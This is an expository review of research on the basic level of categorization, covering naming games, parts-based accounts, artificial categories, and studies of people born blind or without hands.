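Semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, produces a similar reversal. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* reports that healthy adults sort pictures faster and more accurately with "bird" than with "animal", while patients with semantic dementia are faster and more accurate with "animal". According to *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words*, patients usually lose fine distinctions between similar things first, and only later fail to place things in even the broadest categories.

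In *Object categorization*, Rogers and Patterson (2007) connected the two findings. If people had to recognise a dog before they could work out that it was an animal, patients who could no longer recognise dogs should not know that they were animals, but they often do. Rogers and Patterson explained this with an artificial network in which similar things have similar patterns of activity. All animals have fairly similar patterns, so a rough pattern is enough to identify something as an animal, but identifying it as a dog requires a more exact one. The pattern is rough early in recognition, before it has settled, and after brain damage. The theory therefore predicted that healthy people would do better with "animal" than with "dog" if they had to answer very quickly, and an experiment confirmed this.

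People with healthy brains and enough time favor "dog" because dogs are much like one another and unlike other animals. This part of the explanation fits the world-structure account equally well. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, proposed a simplicity-based alternative to the network explanation of the same results.

These patients can keep familiar basic names and apply them to other animals, rather than switching to general names for everything. According to *Frontotemporal dementias*, a patient may still name a cat, a dog and a horse but call a tiger a cat and a zebra a horse, or perhaps just call it an animal. The communication account is mainly about preferences in naming, which are different from advantages in recognition.

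### Choosing a word for a listener

When Rosch's students named pictures, they wrote "chair" even if the packet contained two kinds of chair, but they had no listener to help. Graf, Degen and colleagues added a listener in their 2016 paper *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?* They paired 56 people online and showed both members of each pair the same three pictures. One person knew which picture was the target and typed a message to help the other choose it. The targets came from nine basic categories, with four kinds in each.

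When another dog was on the screen, people usually wrote the specific name, such as "dalmatian". Otherwise they preferred "dog", even when the other two pictures were unrelated and "animal" would have been enough. They used long specific names less often than short ones, so "chihuahua" was less common than "pug". They used specific names more often when the object was an unusual member of its basic category. People rated a panda as a better example of "panda bear" than of "bear", and tended to use the longer name. About a fifth of the successful messages contained only descriptions, such as "barks", and no category name, and the researchers left these out.

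Graf and colleagues modelled the speaker as someone who weighs how much a word helps the listener against how much effort it takes. In a simplified form, the probability of choosing a word is proportional to

exp(λ ln L − c)

where L is the chance that the listener picks the right object after hearing the word, λ is how much the speaker cares about this, and c is the cost of the word. In the full model, the cost depends on length and frequency, and a word can fit one object better than another.

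For a small example with invented weights, let λ be 4 and let each letter cost 0.25. "Dog" then costs 0.75, "animal" 1.5 and "dalmatian" 2.25. Suppose the target is a dalmatian and the other pictures show a greyhound and a squirrel. "Dalmatian" leaves no doubt, so L is 1. "Dog" fits two pictures, so L is 1/2, and "animal" fits all three, so L is 1/3. The scores are −2.25 for "dalmatian", −3.52 for "dog" and −5.89 for "animal". Taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total gives the first row of this table:

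| Other pictures | "dalmatian" | "dog" | "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhound and squirrel | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| Elephant and squirrel | 18% | 81% | under 1% |
| Basketball and chair | 13% | 59% | 28% |

The speaker switches from "dalmatian" to "dog" when the greyhound disappears. The model has no built-in preference for the basic level. With weights fitted to the data, the full model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.96 when averaged by display type and at 0.79 for individual targets. It predicted superordinate names too often, and the last row of the example probably does too. It also did badly with sweets, because people nearly always called gummy bears and jelly beans by their specific names.

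Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *When redundancy is useful*, used a similar trade-off to explain why speakers often give more detail than a listener needs. Speakers in these games use superordinate names so rarely that Kobrock, Uhlemann and Gotzner (2024), in *Superordinate referring expressions in abstraction*, studied them with a new game in which people communicate about whole concepts.

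The model does not explain why basic names tend to be short and frequent, as Graf and colleagues acknowledge. The speaker in the example prefers "dog" in the second row entirely because of word length, and would have no reason to prefer it if "dalmatian" also had three letters. Brown would answer that people use basic names often because the categories are useful, and that common words tend to be short, but the model does not test this. Short names are also not the whole explanation. Tanaka and Taylor cite experiments with artificial categories in which people still recognised things fastest at the basic level after the researchers had controlled for differences between the names.

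### Overlap in words and experience

Van Hoef, Connell and Lynott (2023), in *The effects of sensorimotor and linguistic information on the basic-level advantage*, tried to explain recognition without assuming any levels. They measured the distance between a category and an object in two ways. The first compares the words that tend to occur near each name in 200 million words of British subtitles. The second compares 11 ratings of how much people experience each concept through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands and mouth. On the second measure, "dog" is 0.01 from "animal" and 0.24 from "spaghetti".

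People again matched names to pictures. In two of the experiments, the researchers assumed that everyone who saw a Labrador would silently name it "dog". This assumption set the distance between the word "dog" and the picture to zero, which gave the basic level an advantage. Even so, the two measures did not consistently predict people's answers better than a simple division into three levels.

The last experiment, with 43 people and 132 pictures, used the names people actually give. For one picture of a Labrador, 81% of the names were "dog" and 19% were "Labrador". The distance in word use between "dog" and "Labrador" is 0.519, so the distance between "dog" and this picture was 0.19 × 0.519, or about 0.1. People were again fastest with basic names, by 32 milliseconds over specific names and 53 over general ones. This time the two distances together predicted response times far better than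 the three levels did, with the data about 36,000 times more likely under the model with distances.

This is a good result, but it starts from the names people already prefer. "Dog" is close to most pictures of dogs partly because most people call them dogs. The experiment helps explain why recognition is fast at the level people use for naming, but not why they use that level.

*A Linguistic–Sensorimotor Model of the Basic‐Level Advantage in Category Verification* (Wingfield, van Hoef and Connell, 2024) turns the idea into a computer model with about 40,000 concepts. One part is a network linking words that occur near each other in the subtitles more often than they would by chance. The other is a space where concepts with similar sensory and action ratings are close together. Activating "dog" spreads activation to its neighbours in both parts, and each part can activate the other. The model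 then activates the concept for the pictured object and accepts the object as a member of the category if that concept's activation passes a threshold.

The model performed about as well as people and was more accurate with basic names, although nobody had programmed it to favour them. It had no body or conversations of its own, but its word links came from human speech and its other data from people's ratings of their own experience. Since it needed both kinds of data, defenders of either the body account or the communication account could cite it as support.

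### Agents that invent a code

Artificial agents can learn to communicate without starting from human words. In a typical experiment, one neural network sends symbols that initially have no meaning, and another must use them to pick the right object. Training rewards correct choices. In some games, objects vary in attributes such as colour and shape, and the context determines how many of these the sender must convey. Networks can learn to send broad messages in some contexts and specific ones in others. But the researchers decide how often each level of detail is useful, so their success does not show that networks tend towards a middle level.

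The eight objects in the earlier invented world fall into two superordinate categories, four basic ones and eight specific kinds. Suppose two agents see two different objects at random. The sender names one with a single word, and the receiver has to pick it out. With eight specific words, the receiver always chooses correctly. With four basic words, the two objects share a name one time in seven and the receiver has to guess, so it chooses correctly 93% of the time. With two superordinate words, it chooses correctly 79% of the time.

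If learning and storing words takes no effort, the agents should use all eight. Suppose instead that we account for this effort by subtracting four percentage points from a code's success rate for each word. The specific code then scores 68, the basic code 77 and the superordinate code 71, so the basic code does best. With a penalty of one point per word, the specific code scores highest, and with a penalty of ten, the superordinate code does. The best code also depends on which objects the agents have to tell apart. They would need specific words if they always had to tell one kind of chair from another, but just two words if they only had to tell furniture from tools.

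So agents with no bodies could have reason to settle on a middle level if words take effort and they usually, but not always, need to tell chairs from beds. Their middle level might differ from the human one, because it depends on which objects they meet and confuse. Researchers are still studying how terms like "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" become established in a language; Kobrock's *The role of pragmatic and communicative factors in conceptual abstraction* is one example.

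### What else expertise changes

Defenders of the other two accounts have a good reply to the evidence from experts. Experts know more features, which on the world-structure account can make a narrower category the most informative one. The feature lists fit this reply. Birdwatchers listed an average of 5.1 new behaviours and habitats for each kind of bird, compared with 4.2 for "bird". Dog experts listed 3.2 for each kind of dog and 4.5 for "dog". The reply is weaker in detail than in principle, because category utility matched the experts' recognition times only with an implausible number of extra features.

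The body account can appeal to experts' movements, since the mechanic had handled different engines, and dog experts handle, train and groom their animals. Tanaka and Taylor's results are only weak evidence against this explanation. Birdwatchers mostly just look at birds, yet they used specific names more often than the dog experts did. But dog experts tend to work with only one or two breeds, and only one of the experts tested had direct experience of the breeds in the naming test. A fairer test would show dog experts the breeds they handle every day.

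Rosch's own account always allowed for people's needs. In 1976, Rosch and colleagues wrote that an organism benefits from ignoring differences that are irrelevant to its purposes, and they described the movements people make with objects as typical of "a given culture". Rosch later added that people's needs help determine which features they perceive. Once the world-structure account includes these factors, a shift in the basic level with expertise is no longer evidence against it, but the account predicts less about where that level will be.

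Changing the listener would separate the effects of knowledge and communication more cleanly than comparing experts with novices. A birdwatcher who says "robin" to a fellow birdwatcher might say "bird" to a two-year-old, even though the speaker's body and knowledge and the robin in view are the same. The communication account predicts that switch, and Graf's results make it likely that speakers adapt to their listeners like this. The account explains less about the matching task, where the birdwatchers had nobody to inform and still recognised a robin almost as quickly by its specific name as by "bird".

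## Parts: the link between how things look and what they do

Most of the features that Rosch's students listed for "chair" were parts, such as the legs, seat, back and arms. Building on this observation, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) argued in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* that people divide the world into chairs, tables and lamps because these are the categories that differ in their parts. Their argument leaves open why parts matter. On the body account, parts matter because people use them, sitting on a chair's seat and leaning against its back. The world-structure account is that certain parts tend to occur together, so an object with a seat usually has legs and a back too, regardless of who is looking at it.

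### Counting parts

Tversky and Hemenway began by sorting the features on Rosch's lists for man-made things and fruit. A feature counted as a part if it named a portion of the object, fitted a sentence such as "a saw has a blade", and was called a part by most untrained judges. These tests agreed with one another. Of a saw's features, "handle" and "teeth" counted as parts, but "sharp" and "cuts" did not. The judges also accepted some materials as parts, such as the wood of a guitar. These materials made up 9% of the parts.

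The table gives the percentage of listed features that were parts, before and after judges corrected the lists:

| Lists | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, corrected | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Objects, uncorrected | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Living things, corrected | 40% | 52% | 38% |
| Living things, uncorrected | 25% | 70% | 46% |

In the uncorrected lists, students named fewer parts for a desk lamp than for a lamp, although they surely knew that a desk lamp has a bulb and a switch. Tversky and Hemenway suggested that people leave out parts that seem too obvious to mention. A trunk distinguishes a tree from grass but not a pine from an oak, so people list it for "tree" and omit it for "pine". The lists therefore partly record what people think is worth telling someone, which is closer to the communication account than to the other two.

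Living things were a harder test, because even very broad groups of animals and plants share some parts. Rosch's lists had nothing above "tree", "fish" and "bird", so Tversky and Hemenway also asked 15 students to list features of "plant" and "animal". The corrected list for "animal" had only two parts, a tail and eyes, while "bird" had two legs, wings, feathers and a beak. Students also listed parts earlier at the basic level, where 71% of the parts came in the first half of a student's list, compared with about 50% at the other levels. But the basic level stands out in the lists for living things only when parts are counted separately from other features.

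Parts also distinguish basic categories from one another. Among 20 kinds of furniture, the typical part belonged to one kind, while the typical feature of any other sort belonged to two. The pattern reversed one level down, among ten kinds of table such as card tables and picnic tables, where the typical part belonged to nine kinds and the typical feature of any other sort belonged to two.

### Handles, blades and seats

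The names of parts often describe both a shape and a use. A handle is long, thin and sized for a human hand, and it is for grasping. A seat is a squarish, level surface at a height that suits people, and it is for sitting. By contrast, "red" describes only appearance, and "used for fixing" describes only function.

Tversky and Hemenway thought so many measures favour the same level because parts affect both how things look and what they do. The arrangement of parts largely determines an object's shape, people direct most of their movements at parts, and names follow the divisions that people already see and use. Parts also make a category informative, because someone who sees a handle on an unfamiliar object can guess where to hold it.

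Handles and seats fit the body account well, since their proportions come from human hands and legs. A blade fits it less well, because it cuts whether a hand or a machine moves it. Tversky and Hemenway wrote that parts and behaviour "seem to be related independent of human users". For example, the leaves and trunk of a tree do different jobs for the tree, as the legs and trunk of an elephant do for the elephant.

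Students also rated how good a part each one was, from 1 (very good) to 7. For a chair, the seat scored 1.6, the arms 1.9, the back 2.2 and the legs 3.3. Students seem to have favoured the parts that touch a sitter, since arms scored better than legs even though fewer chairs have arms. But for a saw, the blade scored 1.1 and the handle, which people hold, scored 2.6. A simpler explanation of both results is that students favoured the parts that perform the object's function, which for a chair is supporting a human body. The ratings can't settle this, because nobody told the students what "good" meant, and the most useful parts also tend to be the easiest to see.

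### Categories without shared parts

Murphy pointed out that the parts finding had two possible explanations. People might have a bias towards parts when they form categories, or they might learn from any features that cluster, and parts might be what clusters in real objects. To separate the two, he needed categories whose members had no parts in common, and since he could find no real ones, he made artificial ones.

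His 16 pictures were brightly coloured rectangles with patterns inside, grouped under nonsense names. One branch of the hierarchy went like this:

| Level | Category | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Top | nop | blue or yellow |
| Middle | lar | a wavy edge, with solid squares inside |
| Bottom | pim | large size |

The other middle category under "nop" was "tis", which had a straight edge and wavy lines inside. Murphy varied the positions of the squares and lines from picture to picture so none would look like a fixed part.

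Eight students listed the features they saw, an average of 1 for the top categories, 6.75 for the middle and 7.62 for the bottom. Rosch had found the same steep rise and levelling off for furniture. Four judges then looked for parts and found averages of only 0.5, 1.25 and 1.875 at the same three levels, with no jump at the middle.

The middle level still behaved like a basic level. On a similarity scale from 1 to 9, pairs of pictures that shared only a top-level category scored 2.2, hardly more than the 1.7 for unrelated pictures. Pairs that shared a middle-level category scored 6.5, and those that shared a bottom-level category scored 7.9. Another 18 students learned the names and then judged as quickly as they could whether a picture matched a name. They were fastest with the middle-level names.

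Parts might still take over whenever they are available. Murphy therefore turned to drawings of invented tools for pounding or cutting. Tools in the same middle category had the same parts and overall shape, resembling a hammer or a knife, for example, and the bottom categories differed in one detail, such as the width of the head. He then added features that were not parts. In one version, every hammer-like tool was red with dots and every knife-like tool was plain blue, so colour and texture supported the middle level. In another, all the pounding tools were large, red and dotted and all the cutting tools were small, green and striped, so the added features supported the top level instead. These are the average times to confirm a correct name:

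| Pictures | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 779 ms | 688 ms | 776 ms |
| Plain tools | 980 ms | 811 ms | 862 ms |
| Tools, extra features at the middle level | 955 ms | 854 ms | 1,132 ms |
| Tools, extra features at the top level | 854 ms | 881 ms | 1,072 ms |

In the last row, the middle level no longer has an advantage, although the parts still cluster there. The 27-millisecond difference between the top and middle levels was not significant. Murphy concluded that parts are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a basic level. He thought that members of real basic categories probably share parts because of how the world is arranged. He also acknowledged that vision might pick out parts first and pass them to a learning process that does not favor them.

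### An argument about postage stamps

Tversky and Hemenway (1991) replied sharply in the same issue of the journal. In *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli*, they compared the coloured rectangles to postage stamps. The rectangles had no use and had the same overall shape at every level, whereas the members of real superordinate categories such as furniture are grouped mostly by what they are for. At most, the rectangles resembled the subordinate kinds of a single natural category. Tversky and Hemenway also doubted that the rectangles lacked parts, because people in other studies had called a leopard's spots parts.

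Tversky and Hemenway had a different objection to the tools. They compared adding colour to the middle level to painting all chairs green with red stripes, which would make it harder to tell an armchair from a kitchen chair. The only clear change, they argued, was that responses at the bottom level became slower. In the last version, a tie between the top and middle levels did not prove that the basic level had disappeared. They also thought it fruitless to look for necessary and sufficient conditions, since psychologists had largely given up looking for them even for single categories like "chair".

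Murphy (1991), in *More on parts in object concepts*, answered that ease of telling things apart was exactly his explanation. In his view, a basic category carries a lot of information and is easy to distinguish from its neighbours. He argued that requiring a top-level category to be defined by use assumed an answer to the question he was testing. He conceded that the rectangles were unnatural and hoped someone would repeat the work with more natural objects.

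The first half of Murphy's conclusion holds up fairly well after this exchange. The rectangles look nothing like furniture, but they produced the usual pattern in feature lists, similarity ratings and response times. As with Hoffmann's drawings, an account based only on handling objects would not predict this. Corter and Gluck cite several other experiments with artificial categories that support the same conclusion. One weakness, which the reply did not raise, is that Murphy gave his students written descriptions of each category's distinctive features before he tested them. The experiment therefore shows which categories people use quickly once they know them, but not which ones they would discover alone.

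The second half is less secure. Colour and size had as much effect as parts only when an experimenter made them perfectly consistent across a whole top-level category, which never happens with real furniture. None of the experiments showed that people treat all features alike. *Attribute Conjunctions and the Part Configuration Advantage in Object Category Learning* (Saiki and Hummel, 1996) reports five later experiments in which people learning new categories were particularly sensitive to combinations of a part's shape and its location. So people probably have some bias towards the arrangement of parts. This bias could come from how human vision works, which would still be a fact about the body, though a different one from leg length.

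### One object with two uses

Parts that matter because of what people do with an object can be called use-defined. Structural parts stand out through their shape, movement or growth, regardless of what anyone does with them. Most parts of a chair are a bit of both, so separating the two means changing how the object is used while keeping the object the same.

Gelaes and Thibaut (2006), in *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object*, did this with an invented object called a "puk", a pole with a ring at the top and a container with holes at the bottom. Some participants learned that people pass balloons through the ring to find those that are not too big. Others learned that people paint with the container. All of them then saw pictures of altered objects and decided whether each was a puk. The table shows how often they accepted four kinds of object:

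| Object shown | Age 3 | Age 5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only the part with the taught use | 68% | 87% | 87% |
| Has only the other part | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Useful part reshaped but still working | 39% | 70% | 87% |
| Look-alike of the useful part that cannot work | 21% | 17% | 8% |

People who had learned about balloons based the name on the ring, and people who had learned about painting based it on the container. Even the three-year-olds showed this pattern, although their result, 68%, fell just short of being reliably above chance. Kimchi (1993), in *Basic-level categorization and part-whole perception in children*, had raised a difficulty for the parts explanation. Many psychologists believed that young children see objects as undivided wholes, yet young children use basic categories. But at least with the puk, three-year-olds could attend to a single part.

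The ring and the container were easy to see before anyone explained their use, however, so learning a use only determined which of them people treated as important. The use also need not involve a human body, since a machine could push balloons through a ring. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for the influence of purposes than for the influence of hands and legs.

Computer vision researchers have run into the same division. In *Weakly-Supervised Learning of Dense Functional Correspondences*, Stojanov, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a program to match the spout of a kettle with the neck of a bottle, because both are for pouring. Self-supervised models, which are trained on raw images without human category labels, match the parts of two cats or two cars surprisingly well, but they do worse when the objects belong to different categories. The researchers therefore used a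 language model to name the part that serves each use, and a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together, to locate those parts in pictures. Image features alone seem to capture many structural parts, but in this case the knowledge needed to match parts by use came largely from human language.

### The parts of a chair and a dog

The same distinction can be applied to a chair and a dog:

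| Part | What a person does with it | What any careful observer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Chair seat | sits on it | a flat, level panel held off the floor |
| Chair back | leans against it | an upright panel along one edge |
| Chair arms | rests the forearms on them | a matching pair of bars at the sides |
| Chair legs | usually nothing | posts that hold up everything else |
| Dog's legs | usually nothing | limbs that swing separately and carry the body |
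| Dog's tail | usually nothing | a thin extension that moves on its own |
| Dog's head | pats it | a mass that turns, with jaws that open |

An observer that never sits could find every part of a chair, but would have less reason to treat the seat as special. The students listed a seat for a chair and a top for a table. To this observer, both are flat panels on legs, so it has one less way to tell chairs from tables. The back, the arms and the size still differ, so "chair" could remain a distinct category, though it might not cover quite the same objects. For example, the observer might well group stools, which have no back or arms, with small tables.

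A dog's parts depend much less on people. Its legs and tail move separately whether or not anyone is there, and they grow with the rest of the animal. People can also divide animals by use, as butchers do when they cut a cow into brisket and sirloin, but the students listed wings, beaks, fins and gills for birds and fish. Living things are therefore the best case for the world-structure account. Even for them, a list of parts is not always enough to identify the basic-level category, because a cat also has four legs, a tail and a head. Murphy noted that a bird's legs differ from a cat's even though they share a name. To tell dogs from cats, an observer would have to notice how the parts are shaped and how they move.

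## People born blind or without hands

People born blind have never seen a bird, and people born without hands have never held a hammer in one. If the body shapes concepts, these people should think about birds or hammers differently from everyone else. The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis call this prediction the "different-body/different-concepts hypothesis". It follows from Lakoff and Johnson's view. It also follows from Barsalou's theory of simulation, because people can't re-enact a sight they never had.

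A weak form of the prediction is almost certainly true. Someone born blind will probably know less about the markings of a finch, but that is compatible with any theory of concepts. The body account of the basic level depends on the stronger claim that people with different bodies divide things up differently, or prefer a different level of the same taxonomy.

### Finches and sparkles

Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2025), in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, compared 21 adults who had been blind since birth with 22 sighted adults. Everyone wore a blindfold in a brain scanner, listened to pairs of words and rated how similar they were in meaning, from 1 to 4. Both words in a pair came from the same group, such as birds ("the crow", "the dove") or verbs for giving off light ("to glow", "to sparkle"). The researchers then correlated the average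 ratings of the blind and sighted participants:

| Words | Correlation between blind and sighted ratings |
|---|---|
| Birds | 0.60 |
| Mammals | 0.68 |
| Places, such as barns and swamps | 0.86 |
| Verbs for giving off light | 0.85 |
| Verbs for actions of the mouth | 0.93 |

The two groups agreed about the light verbs nearly as well as they did about sounds and actions. This would be surprising if concepts depended on direct experience, because blind people can't hear or touch light. Hauptman and colleagues think blind people learn these meanings from language. That may be easier for light than for birds, since light verbs differ mainly in brightness and whether the light pulses, whereas birds differ in many small details of shape and colour.

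City life may explain the lower agreement about birds as much as eyesight does. Most participants came from the Baltimore area, and the researchers suspect that the average American city dweller knows little about sparrows and finches beyond their appearance. Blind and sighted people who knew how the two birds feed and nest might agree more.

Blind participants agreed less with one another about mammals than sighted participants did (0.22 against 0.49), so part of the gap between the groups may reflect differences among blind individuals rather than a shared way of thinking about mammals. The researchers also left out one blind person whose ratings were very different from the others', which probably raised the agreement a little.

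The study wasn't about category levels, but one result is relevant to them. Blind participants rated the nouns as more alike overall, and the difference seemed larger for birds and mammals, though this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). If a sparrow and a finch seem more alike to someone who has seen neither, that person has less reason to use a name more specific than "bird". For mammals, names like "fox" and "lion" are already basic-level. If foxes and lions seem more alike, "fox" adds less information to "animal", which could favour the general name. So the same loss of visual detail might strengthen the usual basic level for birds and weaken it for mammals.

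The scans showed much the same organisation in both groups. A region near the midline at the back of the brain responded more to names of animals than to names of places, and a region in the left temporal lobe responded more to verbs, including the light verbs, than to nouns. Hauptman and colleagues concluded that these concepts are independent of the body. They acknowledged that one region could hold visual information in sighted people and information from language in blind people, but found no evidence of this. "Animal" and "place" are very broad categories, though, so two people's brains could both separate them even if one person preferred "bird" and the other "sparrow".

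### Working out what a hippo looks like

An earlier study by the same laboratory, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), shows how a person can know about an animal's appearance without seeing it. 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people received cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. They sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The correlation between the two groups' piles was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

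Sighted people found colour easier to describe than shape or texture. They usually described colour in a word or two, while their descriptions of shape were long and inconsistent. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. This works fairly well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

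The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that a hippo has fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, which would follow from sharks being fish. Most sighted participants said skin, but sharks do have scales, which are too small to see easily.

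When they sorted animals by shape, blind and sighted people both put birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals in different piles. Sighted people also separated gorillas, bears and pandas from animals such as pigs and sheep, whereas blind people tended to put all the land mammals together.

This finding is hard to explain with a simple version of the world-structure account, in which a learner forms the category "bird" by noticing that wings and feathers go together. A blind person who infers that robins must have feathers because they are birds is reasoning from the category to the feature. They probably learned the category at least partly from other people, as the communication account would suggest. However, the inference is correct only because birds really do have feathers. The categories that blind people learn from language carry information about how the world is arranged,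 so the finding is compatible with a world-structure account in which people can learn about that arrangement from one another.

Kim and colleagues pointed out that they had not designed their experiments to test how people classify animals. The cards already had names on them, so the sorting could not show whether blind people would have arrived at "bird" or "bear" without being given the words.

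### Gestures for spoons and bridges

If direct experience matters, blind and sighted people should agree more about a spoon, which both can handle, than about a lion. Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted*, with 30 sighted Turkish speakers and 30 who had been blind from birth or an early age. Participants heard words for animals, large objects such as a bridge, and things people handle, such as a spoon. They had six seconds to convey each one to an imagined viewer without speaking, and afterwards they listed features for the same words.

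Blind participants produced gestures for spoons and similar objects as often as sighted participants did, but less often for large objects and animals. They less often traced an outline in the air or acted out an animal's movements. The feature lists also showed that the two groups shared much of their knowledge. Mamus and colleagues found that the groups differed in fine details, especially for animals, for which blind participants listed fewer features perceived through the senses.

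This is good evidence that the senses affect what people know about a thing, and the difference is largest where it should be if the theory is right. The gestures may exaggerate the difference, though, because drawing a bridge in the air for someone else to see is a skill, and a person who has never seen a drawing or another person's gestures has had little chance to learn it.

Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, had 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rate how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses. The question was about people in general because Speed and colleagues assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer zero for vision every time. The blind participants gave the same ratings for vision as the sighted ones, which shows that blind people know what others see. The ratings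 for touch are more informative, because the blind participants gave higher ones for food, musical instruments and everything else except animals, which included some that few people ever touch, such as alligators and storks.

Hauptman and colleagues and Mamus and colleagues both found that blind and sighted people differed most over animals. This is hard to explain with an account based on handling objects, since blind and sighted people alike rarely handle most animals. The result fits better with the part of the body account that concerns perception, and equally well with the idea that blind people have fewer features to work with.

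### Recognising a hammer without hands

People born without hands provide a more direct test of the claim about movement. If knowing how to swing a hammer is part of the concept of a hammer, someone who has never been able to swing one should be worse at understanding what it is. In research that included a 2014 paper on recognising objects, the psychologist Gilles Vannuscorps tested a person with upper limb aplasia, a condition in which the arms fail to develop normally. He found that people can recognise and understand objects like hammers efficiently without any motor representation of how to use them. Evidence from patients with damage to the motor system also supported this finding.

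Similarly, people with limb aplasia showed no detectable advantage for verbs naming actions they had performed, such as writing, over verbs naming actions they had never performed, such as shovelling. Each person served as their own control, since a difference in general ability or education would affect both sets of verbs.

The body does make a difference in harder tasks. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* describes a test in which people born without upper limbs watched animations that showed an actor only as a few moving dots at the joints. Vannuscorps concluded that a person's own ability to make a movement helps them recognise it in others only when the movement is hard to see. *Maturation and experience in action representation* (2015) found that people born without one hand were slower and less accurate than others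 at judging how they would grip something, even when they imagined using the hand they had. But these tasks are about movements, and someone who is slow to work out the best grip for a hammer can still recognise the hammer at once.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* sets out the reasoning behind such studies. If people without a certain kind of experience perform a task as well as everyone else, that experience is not necessary for the task. But people who have the experience might still use it. For example, a person with hands might use memories of hammering to recognise a hammer, even though a person without hands recognises it another way.

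### Hands, feet and tools in the brain

In people with hands, part of the visual cortex responds to pictures of both hands and tools. An obvious explanation is that people constantly see their own hands holding tools. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017), in *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, looked for the same overlap in five people born without hands by showing them pictures of hands, feet, tools and large objects such as tables and refrigerators. According to the Harvard Gazette (2017), four of the five had the usual overlap, and Vannuscorps suggested that it may be innate.

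With only five people in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people born without hands who have the overlap runs from about 28% to over 99%. But even one clear case shows that the overlap can develop in someone who has never used a tool by hand.

In Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017), Ella Striem-Amit went further and suggested that the overlap might develop "regardless of any experience at all". The study can't establish that, because the participants had spent their lives watching other people use tools with their hands. Scanning the relatives of people born without hands, a test Striem-Amit mentioned, would help. These relatives have often seen someone use tools with their feet but have not done so themselves. There were also signs that personal experience had some effect. An account of the study in Indian Bureaucracy mentions that some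 participants seemed to have a similar overlap between areas for feet and areas for tools.

Later research looked at movement itself. *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands* (Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues, 2020) found that some brain areas respond to a type of action, such as reaching or grasping, whichever limb performs it. In August 2025, a Georgetown University team led by Florencia Martinez Addiego and Yuqi Liu extended this to tools by scanning people as they used them with their hands or feet, including people born without hands who had used their feet all their lives.

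In the results summarised in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities*, the primary motor and touch areas, which deal with particular parts of the body, distinguished hand from foot in both groups. Higher motor areas responded to the type of action, regardless of which limb carried it out. *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part* reports shared responses even when 18 people with hands and seven without them only watched someone use a tool.

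These findings suggest a way to keep the claim that shared movements hold a category together, which is to define the movements more broadly. When Rosch and colleagues counted movements, two descriptions matched only if they mentioned the same part of the body. By that rule, a person who hammers with a foot and a person who hammers with a hand would share almost no movements. They would share an action if "hammering" could mean driving in a nail by any means. But that action no longer depends much on having a human hand, and a machine with a suitable gripper could do it too. The more broadly the body account defines an action, the less reason there is to expect different bodies to produce different categories.

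### What a different body leaves unchanged

People born blind or without hands share nearly everything else with other people, including the names they grow up hearing. The blind child Kelli, whose case Hauptman and colleagues cite, learned to use "look", "see" and colour words at about the same age as sighted children. On the communication account, hearing the same names is enough to explain why a blind speaker of English would say "dog" like everyone else.

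Blind people and most people born without hands still sit on chairs by bending their knees and leaning back, the movements Rosch's students described. Neither condition is therefore a good test of the body account for "chair". Hammers are a better test for people without hands, and birds for people without sight.

A person born without hands who eats with a foot usually uses the same spoon as everyone else, and has to adapt to a handle made for a hand. That person could still learn a distinction between spoons and forks that other people's hands helped to create.

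If the brain's overlap between hands and tools is innate, as Vannuscorps suggested, it presumably exists because the participants' ancestors had hands. This would be a problem for a body account based on each person's own experience, but it would support one in which human bodies shaped human brains over many generations. Peelen, Bracci and colleagues (2013), in *Tool Selectivity in Left Occipitotemporal Cortex Develops without Vision*, found that a brain region that responds to pictures of tools in sighted people also responds selectively to the names of tools in people born blind. Either evolution or personal experience might explain this too, since people born blind had ancestors who could see and use tools by touch.

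These results therefore count most against the version of the body account in which each person's own sight and movements create their categories. That version did not predict that a person without hands would understand tools efficiently, or that people who have never seen light would agree about "glow" and "sparkle". The results don't weaken the historical version, in which bodies shaped vocabulary or brains long ago, mainly because it makes no prediction about such individuals. They only slightly weaken the world-structure account, since touch, hearing and conversation can replace much of what is missing. The communication account fits the results best, but these studies could not have refuted it, because every participant had learned a human language.

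### Testing the level itself

These studies measured how similar people judge two animals to be, what they know about an animal's appearance, how they mime a bridge, or which brain areas respond to a tool. None measured which level blind people or people without hands prefer, either by counting how often they used names like "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair" or by timing how quickly they confirmed them. These groups probably have the same basic level as other people, since the evidence suggests that their concepts are largely the same, but the studies don't show this.

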